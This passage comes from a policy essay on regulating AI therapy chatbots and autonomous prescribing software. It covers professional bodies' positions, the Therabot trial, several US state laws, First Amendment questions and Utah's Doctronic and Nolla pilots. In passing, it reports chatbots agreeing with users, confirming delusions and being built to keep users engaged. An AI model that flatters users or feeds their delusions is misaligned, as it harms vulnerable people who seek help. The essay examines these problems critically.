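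The demand on liability could help that person. It would make developers liable for injuries that result from their failure to build in evidence-based practices and standards of care, whether or not a clinician was involved. However, makers of general-purpose chatbots could argue that they never offered care and so had no standard of care to meet.

The American Psychiatric Association later published an overview of AI in mental health care, in 2025, and also surveyed its members. Its *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) reports that 80% of the more than 2,000 psychiatrists who took part were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. The association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026) reports that they were divided about treatment: 40% thought AI-assisted treatment was riskier than traditional methods,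 and 38% thought AI would make professionals more effective.

In its *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026), the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry asks for state and federal rules to prevent automated systems from withholding needed care or overriding clinical judgement. According to a footnote, AI helped to create the statement.

### A ban, duties for developers, or accountable clinicians

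In June 2026 the College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, the Psychological Society of Ireland and the Irish Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy called for an immediate ban on AI therapy. The Cork Independent's *Calls for ban on AI therapy* gives their reasons. An AI has no legal or ethical obligation to alert others to a risk, and no ability to do so. It may confirm or add to a person's delusions. Users don't know what good therapy looks like, so they can't tell when they aren't getting it. They may also come to depend on artificial company instead of building real relationships.

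Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 of the center's mental health patients. They found that AI-induced psychosis was rare overall and most common among people in a first episode of psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Records can miss cases, since a clinician has to ask about chatbots and write down the answer. Even so, the finding supports the Irish bodies' concern about a vulnerable group more than it supports a ban for everybody.

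A ban also needs a definition of therapy. Many US state laws on AI therapy cover only products sold as therapy, so people can still use ChatGPT for the same purpose. But if a ban covered any supportive conversation about distress, a chatbot could do little for a lonely widower beyond giving him a phone number.

The Australian Psychological Society wanted the government to regulate AI developers. In its *Submission to the Department of Health and Aged Care Consultation* (2024), the society argued that developers are best placed to deal with data security, transparency and fairness, and warned that more layers of regulation for practitioners would add to the paperwork AI is supposed to reduce. It also proposed that a psychologist who follows a standard consent process should automatically count as complying with privacy and consent law.

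The Australian Psychological Society's demands on technology were much tougher. It asked for legislation to prohibit autonomous AI "in relation to mental health", including making inferences or predictions about it, across health, disability, social security, private insurance and veterans' affairs. Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that concludes from a user's messages that she is depressed and suggests she see a doctor. The society also wanted to stop AI services from claiming to be equivalent to a human professional or to have human qualities such as empathy.

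The Australian Psychological Society has since written professional guidelines for its own members. *Using AI in psychological practice* makes psychologists solely responsible for outcomes and requires a client's written consent to each specific tool. Because the guidelines aren't law, they don't contradict the 2024 submission outright, but they place more of the burden on psychologists than the submission suggested.

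The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists (RANZCP) also stresses that doctors remain legally and ethically accountable for decisions informed by AI. RANZCP's *Artificial intelligence and psychiatry* illustrates this with invented cases. In one, a psychiatrist taking after-hours calls asks an AI how to answer a patient with suicidal thoughts and pastes its wording into a text message without reviewing it. The message does not involve the emergency services, and the patient later deteriorates. RANZCP tells members to check outputs against source data and to record their own reasoning. This advice should make psychiatrists more careful, but it can't help patients who never contact a psychiatrist.

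### Does therapy need a human?

The case for a human therapist, as these organisations make it, has three premises:

1. A therapist must sometimes act outside the conversation to protect the patient or somebody else.
2. Patients need to know that what they say is confidential.
3. The relationship with the therapist is part of what makes therapy work.

If only a human can meet these needs, therapy requires a human.

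The first premise is hard to dispute. If a man tells his therapist that he has bought a gun and means to shoot his brother, she can phone the police, while a chatbot can display a crisis number that he can ignore. However, a company could pass such conversations to trained staff, and a legislature could require it to. So this premise is a reason to have people on call, but they needn't be present in every session.

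The software would also have to recognise the danger. Golden and Aboujaoude describe a study by Moore and colleagues in which widely used models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts and did worst on delusions. Licensed therapists responded appropriately to 93% of the same material. Companies have since replaced those models. Their replacements may do better, although newer and larger models in the study were not consistently better.

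Confidentiality is mainly a matter of law. Therapists have a duty to keep secrets, but according to a complaint reported by 404 Media, the terms of some chatbot platforms let companies use conversations to train AI, target advertisements or sell data. Legislators could give those companies a duty of confidentiality too, so the need for confidentiality doesn't show that the therapist must be human. It also conflicts with the first premise, because staff who watch for danger have to read what users write. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that people may feel more privacy and less stigma when they confide in an AI, and cites a survey in which 33% of teenagers would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. Some of them would presumably say less if they knew a stranger might read it and call the police. Human therapists usually deal with the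 same conflict by explaining the limits of confidentiality at the start.

The argument depends most on the relationship between patient and therapist. A strong, trusting bond, known as the therapeutic alliance, is one of the most reliable predictors of successful treatment. The American Psychological Association argues that a relationship with an AI is one-sided, so a chatbot creates only a "false sense" of alliance. It adds that many chatbots tend to agree with users, whereas therapists are trained to challenge patients when that is in the patient's interest. Hugh Morley, of Cork Counselling Services, told the Cork Independent that counsellors try to make themselves redundant, while an algorithm will try to keep the user engaged. But that is a fault of products built to hold attention, and a developer could build a chatbot that encourages people to stop using it.

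### The Therabot trial and the waiting list

Golden and Aboujaoude summarise the best test so far, a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College. The trial assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of eating disorders either to use Therabot or to join a waiting list. Users had open-ended conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy and sent an average of 260 messages over 24 days. Their symptoms fell significantly more than the waiting-list group's at both four and eight weeks, and they rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients typically rate theirs with human therapists.

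This weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it. A questionnaire measures how the patient feels about the relationship, and the American Psychological Association objects that this feeling is false. But the research linking alliance to recovery also relies heavily on such ratings. If the patient's sense that someone understands her is what helps, a false sense might help too, at least for eight weeks. No one knows whether it would last through a bereavement or a year of treatment.

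The trial has other limits. Participants reported their own symptoms and knew whether they had the chatbot, so hope and attention could explain some of the improvement. No independent team has repeated the trial. The result is also weak evidence about ChatGPT, which was not designed to deliver therapy. The American Psychological Association accepts that some purpose-built tools have shown benefits, but finds too few large, high-quality trials even of those. By October 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI product for mental health.

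It is also unclear how independently Therabot worked. Golden and Aboujaoude write that clinicians reviewed every message before it reached a participant. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the trial's investigators, mentions only "human monitoring" in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. Prior review would have meant approving about 27,000 replies, assuming half the participants had the chatbot and it answered each message once. If clinicians did this, the trial tested a chatbot with a human in the loop. If staff read the conversations afterwards and stepped in when necessary, it tested something much closer to what a company could offer millions of people. Jacobson thinks that no generative AI is ready to treat diagnosed conditions without human oversight.

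A waiting list is a weak comparison for most questions, and the American Psychological Association wants researchers to move on to comparing chatbots with established treatments. But many patients are choosing between a chatbot and a waiting list, because there are too few therapists, especially in rural areas, and many don't accept insurance. For somebody who would otherwise get no care for six months, whether Therabot is better than nothing and how often it does harm matter more than whether it equals a good psychologist.

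Experts in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' discussion disagree about whether a human must always be in the loop. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman believes so. Hank Greely would drop the requirement, but only if those who promote AI showed that care is at least as good without it. Robert Levenson wants to compare how often terrible events, such as suicides, occur with chatbots and with human therapists, who also miss warning signs. Nobody can yet make that comparison properly, because a trial of 210 people is too small to measure such rare events, and reports of deaths don't include how many people a chatbot helped.

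The American Psychological Association has asked researchers to find out whether AI can safely support patients on long waiting lists. A study could give everyone on a list the same chatbot and randomly assign them to one of two kinds of supervision. For half the patients, a clinician would approve each reply. For the other half, a clinician would step in only when the software flagged a problem.

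## Can the law reserve therapy for human professionals?

US state legislatures have given psychologists' and social workers' organisations part of what they asked for. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts eighteen state laws on the subject by October 2026, none of them in force eighteen months earlier. The laws use three techniques. Some ban anyone from delivering therapy through AI, others forbid chatbots to present themselves as licensed professionals, and others require chatbots to tell users that they are not human.

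States have long barred people without a licence from practising psychology or calling themselves psychologists. Bans on practice are hard to word because friends also listen, reassure and give advice. Title rules are easier to enforce, since an investigator only has to check which title the chatbot uses, but a company can comply by removing the title without changing what the chatbot does. Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are software helps only people who might otherwise mistake them for a person.

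Moen, who writes for the app maker Veisund, finds laws specifically about AI therapy in six states: Illinois, Nevada, Utah, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, leaves out Utah, which permits such chatbots, and adds Colorado and Maine. Moen included only laws he could read on an official source, which may explain part of the difference. Ruder also uses "ban" loosely, since the list includes Tennessee, whose law covers only how companies advertise.

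### The Illinois ban

The best-known ban is the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025. It defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Nobody may provide, advertise or offer such services to the public, through internet-based AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts them. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

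Much of the act concerns what licensed therapists may do with AI. They may use it for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages that contain no therapeutic advice, and for "supplementary support", which includes writing up therapy notes, finding referrals and looking for trends in anonymised data. The therapist stays fully responsible for everything the software produces. If she records or transcribes a session and uses AI on it, she must first tell the client in writing what the tool is for and get written consent. A clause in general terms of use does not count as consent.

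A therapist may not let AI do any of four things:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without her review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

The act lets AI draft a treatment plan if the therapist approves it, which is an ordinary human-in-the-loop rule. The rules on conversation and emotions are stricter, because a therapist's review doesn't make either use lawful. The act seems to forbid a psychologist from using software to search her recorded sessions for signs of suicidal thinking that she missed, even if she checks every result herself. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences discussion, Robert Levenson imagined this use and asked whether any client would want a therapist without such a tool if it proved reliable.

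The act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers and music therapists but expressly excludes physicians. Read literally, this would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, so legislators probably meant to leave physicians to the state's medical licensing law. In that case, the four prohibitions don't bind psychiatrists, who could use software to detect emotions even though psychologists could not.

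The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not specify whether violations are counted by product, user or conversation. For a chatbot with 50,000 users in Illinois, the maximum could be $10,000 if the product counts as one violation, or $500 million if each user does.

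Both chambers passed the act unanimously. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) supported it, and its legislative director, Kyle Hillman, called it "a win for both public protection and professional integrity", according to Southern Illinois Now. *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), published by Data Privacy and Security Insider, quotes a description of the law that also lists "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers as an aim. The act's statement of purpose mentions only people who seek therapy.

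### Nevada, Utah and California

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from stating or implying that their AI is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or that it can provide professional mental health care. Companies also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as such care if a person provided it. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of their counsellors, psychologists and social workers. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the Nevada chapter of NASW claims to have "led the charge" for the law.

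Nevada is stricter than Illinois with clinicians, and its rules cover psychiatrists. Clinicians there may use AI only for administrative work, such as scheduling, billing and managing session notes, and they must check the accuracy of any notes it generates. They may not use it to draft treatment plans, which Illinois allows. Breaking these rules is unprofessional conduct, for which a licensing board can discipline the clinician.

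In both states, a psychologist may not give a patient a therapeutic chatbot to use between sessions, even if she reads the conversations every morning, but the patient can still use ChatGPT on his own. This result is perverse because the ban is easiest to enforce against psychologists, who can lose their licences, even though they would have provided some supervision.

Utah regulates mental health chatbots rather than banning them. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (HB 452, 2025), a chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the user gains access, again after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell what users type, or use it to choose which advertisements they see. It may share health information only in limited cases, for example with a health care provider if the user consents.

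HB 452 also gives companies a defence if the state accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its professional licensing law. To qualify, a company must file a written safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists help to develop and review the chatbot, how the company responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and how it tests the chatbot to ensure that it poses "no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed therapist. The testing standard is sensible but hard to meet. Even the Therabot trial was too small to compare suicide rates, and most companies have less evidence. The law doesn't require any official to approve the policy, so a company could file a weak one and leave a court to decide later whether it was good enough.

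The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends the state's existing rules on professional titles to anyone who develops or deploys AI. It also prohibits any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed person is providing the chatbot's advice. Licensing boards can seek a court order against a company that breaks these rules, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. The California Medical Association and the union SEIU California supported the bill, according to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law* (2025).

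It is unclear how far AB 489 extends beyond titles. Epstein Becker Green's *The AI Doctor Is Out* suggests that professional terminology and even a conversational tone could violate it. The claim about tone seems doubtful, since the text covers only terms, letters and phrases. A chatbot that began a sentence with "in my clinical experience" would be a much clearer case of a violation.

### The laws of 2026

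Moen reports that Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois act almost word for word in June 2026. Vermont passed its own ban the same month. Tennessee's law is a single sentence that forbids companies from advertising or representing AI as a qualified mental health professional. It lets users sue, unlike the 2025 laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah.

California nearly joined the states with a ban through Senate Bill 903, which had the same title as the Illinois act. Its sponsors included the California Psychological Association, the state's marriage and family therapists and a health workers' union, according to the California Legislature's *Mental health professionals*. The bill passed by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the governor vetoed it on 30 September.

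The more common kind of law covers companion chatbots, which users talk to as friends or partners. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states. They require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for referring people with suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's version, SB 243, also requires companies to report how they handle these cases, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. In September 2026 the state added SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue under SB 1119, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

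### An hour about depression

Owen, an invented user, has slept badly for a month. He tells a general-purpose chatbot that he can't see the point of anything. It asks about his sleep and appetite, points out that he is treating one bad review at work as proof that he is a failure, and helps him plan a short walk for each day of the week. It then suggests that he see a doctor. A cognitive behavioural therapist might do much the same in an early session. The chatbot never calls itself a therapist, and the company markets it for writing emails and computer code.

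| Law | Main technique | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Does it reach Owen's conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 | Bans the act | Professional regulation department; $10,000 per violation | Arguable |
| Nevada, AB 406 | Bans the act and protects titles | State health division; $15,000 per violation | Probably not |
| Utah, HB 452 | Requires disclosure and privacy | Consumer protection division; $2,500 per violation | Probably |
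| California, AB 489 | Protects titles | Licensing boards; each use of a term counts separately | No |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | Protects titles | State consumer protection law; $5,000 per violation, and users can sue | No |

Utah's law probably applies because it doesn't depend only on what the company claims. A product counts as a mental health chatbot if it holds therapist-like conversations and "a reasonable person would believe" that it can help to manage or treat a mental health condition. Many US adults already use chatbots this way, so this belief is not unusual. The company could reply that the definition describes a whole product, not a single conversation. If that argument failed, the company would have to disclose that the chatbot is AI and protect Owen's data, but it could continue the conversation without involving a clinician.

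The answer in Illinois depends on whether the regulator considers the product's general purpose or the particular conversation. The company does not provide its general-purpose chatbot "to" improve anyone's mental health, but the chatbot's replies to Owen were plainly meant to improve his. The company might also rely on the exemption for self-help, though "materials and educational resources" describes a workbook better than software that replies to the user. If the ban does apply, the chatbot would have to turn Owen away or the company would have to find a licensed professional to conduct the conversation. The same question arises under Rhode Island's law, which has a similar structure.

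In Nevada, the company would argue that it had not "specifically programmed" the chatbot to provide mental health care. That defence would be weaker if the company had hired psychologists to train the chatbot to respond well to depressed users, which gives companies a reason not to take such care. Nevada's rule on claims could still apply if the chatbot told Owen that it could treat his depression.

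A companion chatbot law would apply only if the product met the law's definition of a companion. Even then, Owen would get a notice that he was talking to AI. He hasn't mentioned suicide, so the company might not have to refer him to a crisis service.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences page describes three ways to classify a chatbot like Owen's. If it counted as therapy, a licensed clinician would have to prescribe it and monitor the results. If it counted as therapy without a clinician, it would resemble an over-the-counter medicine, and regulators would check whether its maker's claims were true. If it counted as a friend or companion, it might need much less regulation. Checking claims is the easiest of these approaches for a state, but there are none to check for Owen's chatbot.

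A legislature could instead base a company's duties on what users discuss, whatever the company calls its product. Once a user had discussed depression for more than a few minutes, the company would have to follow a tested procedure. This would come closer to meeting the American Psychological Association's demand for standards "regardless of intent". It would also require software that recognises when a user is depressed, and Illinois forbids its therapists to use such software.

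### Enforcement and effects

Pennsylvania is not on Moen's or Ruder's list of states with AI therapy laws, but it has sued Character.AI for unlicensed medical practice over chatbots that posed as psychiatrists (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). A state may therefore be able to act against the worst impersonators without a new law.

In August 2026, seven months after California's new title law, AB 489, took effect, CalMatters' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) reported that anyone could still talk to a chatbot character named "Psychologist", which described itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening". The name looks like the kind of term that AB 489 covers, although the company might argue that a disclaimer makes clear that no licensed person is involved.

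Boards may be slow to find violations if they wait for complaints. In *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected the cost of enforcing that bill to depend on the number of complaints and the investigations that followed. Users who like their chatbot have no reason to complain about it, and those who have become dependent on it may be the least likely to. Boards could look for violations themselves by testing popular chatbots, which would take an investigator a few minutes each.

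A ban on AI therapy works if it sends patients to a therapist, but it may make them less safe if they switch from a purpose-built therapy app to a general-purpose chatbot. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may be denying its residents a safe and effective new treatment. The evidence doesn't show that most products are safe and effective, but the concern about access is reasonable. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored California's ban, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

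Researchers could measure how the Illinois law affected users by comparing the state with its neighbours before and after August 2025. They would need to ask people about every kind of chatbot they used when distressed, and whether they saw a professional. Counting the therapy apps withdrawn from Illinois would show whether companies obeyed the law, but not what happened to the apps' users.

### Federal pre-emption

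Congress could override many of these laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, but the Senate left it out of its version of the bill. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state rules, except those on child safety. Tyroch cited the moratorium and the order when she asked the AMA for model legislation.

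An executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, the federal government has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute. WilmerHale reports that in late September 2026 leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours industry self-regulation over government oversight. Companies' promises don't override state law either, unless Congress turns them into a statute that does. As of 25 October, Moen had found no federal statute on AI therapy.

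Pre-emption would probably not affect all the state laws equally. States traditionally license the professions, so Congress might well leave in place the limits on how psychologists use AI. Duties on chatbot companies are the more obvious target. If Congress kept the order's exception for child safety, California's audits for children would have a better chance of surviving than Illinois's protection for adults. Pennsylvania's suit would also be harder to pre-empt if it rests on an ordinary licensing law, which is not specifically about AI.

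The AMA policy that Tyroch reprints calls for "clear national governance policies" on health care AI and rejects voluntary compliance as insufficient. A strict federal law could therefore suit the AMA better than fifty different state laws, but a federal law that replaced state laws with self-regulation would contradict its policy.

### Is therapy protected speech?

Therapy consists largely of talking, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who offered only talk therapy, challenged Colorado's ban on therapy that aims to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, known as conversion therapy. The Supreme Court decided her case, *Chiles v. Salazar*, on 31 March 2026.

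The Court ruled for her by eight votes to one. Colorado argued that its ban regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. The majority rejected this and found that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, restricts speech because of its content and viewpoint, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026). Such a restriction must pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply that test, though SCOTUSblog reports that the justices strongly hinted the ban would fail.

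A chatbot company could cite the ruling in a challenge to Illinois's law. It would argue that if a counsellor's words to a client are speech and not merely conduct, so are a chatbot's, and the state may not forbid a conversation because it is about depression. The company would first have to show that software's output is protected speech or that users have a right to receive it, and neither point is settled.

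Illinois would have a better defence than Colorado. Colorado allowed counsellors to express one view about a young client's sexuality or gender but not the opposite view. The Illinois ban restricts who may offer therapy, and it applies whatever an AI therapist says. The Daily Signal's *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the majority opinion, called the question in *Chiles* "a narrow one". Illinois might still have to explain why a rule that depends on the subject of a conversation is not based on content.

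If a court applied strict scrutiny, protecting suicidal people would surely count as a compelling interest. The harder question would be whether Illinois needs a ban to protect them. A challenger could point to Utah, which tries to protect the same people with disclosure, privacy rules and an incentive to test for safety. Illinois would then need evidence that these milder measures fail. Its stated aim of protecting providers' jobs would not help its case, and a challenger would probably cite that aim against it.

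Title and disclosure laws are safer from legal challenge. Middle Tennessee State University's *Chiles v. Salazar* lists fraud among the exceptions to the Court's suspicion of restrictions on the content of speech, and a chatbot's invented licence number is close to fraud. Courts also tend to accept laws that require a business to state plain facts about its product, such as that it is software. These laws would do little for Owen, because he was never deceived.

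Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the ruling threatened far more than bans on conversion therapy. According to CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*, she warned that it might make therapies that consist only of speech "effectively unregulatable", even through licensing standards or malpractice liability. If she is right, states will struggle to discipline human therapists for harmful things they say to patients. Patients could then infer less from a licence about the quality of their care, and states would have a weaker reason to reserve therapy for licensed people.

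## Should AI be allowed to diagnose and prescribe without a physician?

While Illinois and Nevada were reserving therapy for licensed people, Utah suspended parts of its licensing law so that Doctronic's software could renew prescriptions. The state and the company signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service went live in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, set a term of twelve months and allowed Doctronic to request one extension of up to twelve more.

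### How a renewal works

To renew her blood-pressure tablets, Ruth has to prove her identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software then searches a national database of dispensed prescriptions for a more recent one. If it finds a different dose, it passes her to a physician. Otherwise, the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It applies clinical guidelines to her answers and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or refers her case to a physician. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician. Ruth can also ask for a physician at any point.

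The service covers contraceptives and common long-term medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that the list has 192 drugs. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

Human checks become lighter as more patients use the service. Utah has since approved a similar design for Nolla, a company whose software issues first prescriptions for acne.

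| Physician's check | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards | Every case for the next 1,000 patients | Daily reviews for the next 500 patients |
| Afterwards, on a sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Weekly |

Under the signed agreement, sampling begins only in Doctronic's third phase. The larger change comes earlier, at the 251st patient, when renewals start taking effect before any physician has seen them, which means the software is managing care.

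To make this lawful, the state promised not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against the renewals. It also promised not to discipline the clinician whose name appears on an AI-handled renewal as the "named prescriber", so she cannot lose her licence over it, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Read literally, this condition removes her protection if she phones the patient to check something, which a licensing law would normally encourage her to do.

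### Who pays if a renewal causes harm

Under the agreement, an injured patient can still pursue every legal remedy against Doctronic, and the company has to protect the state's AI office and licensing division from claims over its work.

In its terms of service, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The office reasoned that the company was, "as a functional matter, exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

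The proposal was sensible, but it came four months after launch. Even an unenforceable clause can lead an injured patient to think that calling a lawyer is pointless.

### The early results

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it knew of no serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its clinicians disagreed with the software from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, which included round-the-clock service, support for several languages and, in some cases, more thorough medical histories.

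The safety record is mildly reassuring, but a physician authorised every renewal, so the record reflects physicians and software working together. The cases where they disagreed are more informative because they show what the software would have done alone. The office's update gives the company's ratings of those cases but not how many there were.

Doctronic also cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits when it applied to join the programme. Its software and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%, which suggests that most of the disagreements didn't affect treatment. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the software's in 36.1% of cases. However, both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from noticing that a patient should stop a drug she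 has taken for years.

### The licensing board's objections

Eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter of 20 April calling for the pilot to be suspended. They argued that "Each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a physician may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect or a new interaction. Patients who keep renewing without assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also accused the state, which had not consulted them, of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. The board's chair, Alan Smith, summarised the state's attitude as "And no, you don't have a say in it" (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

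The state refused to suspend the pilot the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the state had no financial interest in the company, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to look at the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. Their main reason for refusing was that a physician was reviewing every decision. That answered the objection in April, but it will no longer apply in the pilot's second phase, which is the phase that worried the board.

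The board was also comparing the software with a physician who reassesses the patient at each renewal, while the AI office was comparing it with ordinary practice. In its May memorandum, the office pointed out that a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of 30 days, or of the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

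This is a fair reply to the claim that every refill now gets a reassessment, but it doesn't show that refills are safe without one. The office acknowledged that a pharmacist talks to the patient and may know her, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness.

### What the software cannot see

Suppose a doctor at Ruth's nursing facility stopped her blood-pressure tablets after she fainted. A database of dispensed prescriptions wouldn't record that decision, and the old bottle is still in her bathroom. The chatbot will ask about recent illness, and if she mentions fainting, it should refer her to a physician. If she forgets, it may renew a drug that could make her faint again. A physician reviewing the renewal with the same information could also miss that the drug had been stopped. In this case, a person or an AI would need to read Ruth's medical record.

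The AI office considered requiring access to that record, or a free telehealth appointment, before any renewal. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records and ask for a reason if they refuse. The office was worried about patients who have no regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of Utah adults. A strict rule could exclude many of the people the service is most likely to help.

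The office also argued that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. This is hard to accept, because Doctronic's list includes metformin, several statins and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. The office's own memorandum names metformin and statins among the drugs for which laboratory results are relevant, and it also mentions thyroid tests.

Clinical experts had removed several of the riskier drugs from the list before launch but left flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns, the office proposed removing it. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed that the chatbot ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery before every refill, and bring in a physician if any answer was worrying. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results,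 a physician's visit at about three months and a review twice a year. The office proposed similar visits for patients taking long-term steroids or one diuretic.

The licensing board therefore had useful advice to give, and the state should have consulted it before January. These proposals would also make the service less autonomous for the patients most at risk. Automated refills save less time for patients who still have to see a physician on schedule.

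The office weighed these risks against the harm from patients not taking their medicines, which by one estimate is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Easier renewal would prevent only some of these deaths, because people also miss doses when they forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford the drug.

### From renewals to diagnosis

Nolla's software makes the first prescribing decision itself, whereas a renewal continues one that a clinician has already made. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software examines photographs of an adult's face and structured clinical information, then chooses from a set of approved treatments. It can prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, and it doesn't treat severe acne. The pilot started in autumn 2026 and is due to end in October 2027.

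Acne is a reasonable place to start, because topical treatments rarely do serious harm and patients can see whether their skin is improving. Nolla has announced that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. At that rate, clinicians would have chosen differently for up to 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage. The disagreements could all be over slightly different creams, or they could include a few missed diagnoses, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

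Utah had also approved an app called August AI, which will authorise routine prescription refills, and an AI that designs pelvic floor exercise plans, though neither had begun by early October. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the experiment. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI.

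It is unclear whether these pilots are legal. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device, whether it needed the FDA's permission before launch, and whether software can lawfully prescribe at all. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

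Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the pilots, described the principle as "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. He meant that automation should support human judgement, but the phrase also describes a gap in regulation. The FDA should test the software if it is a device, and the state should require a licence if it is doing a doctor's job. However, Doctronic argues that its AI belongs to medical practice, Utah has waived the licensing rules for it, and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, so Utah's AI office is the main public body checking whether the software works.

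### Four ways to make autonomy permanent

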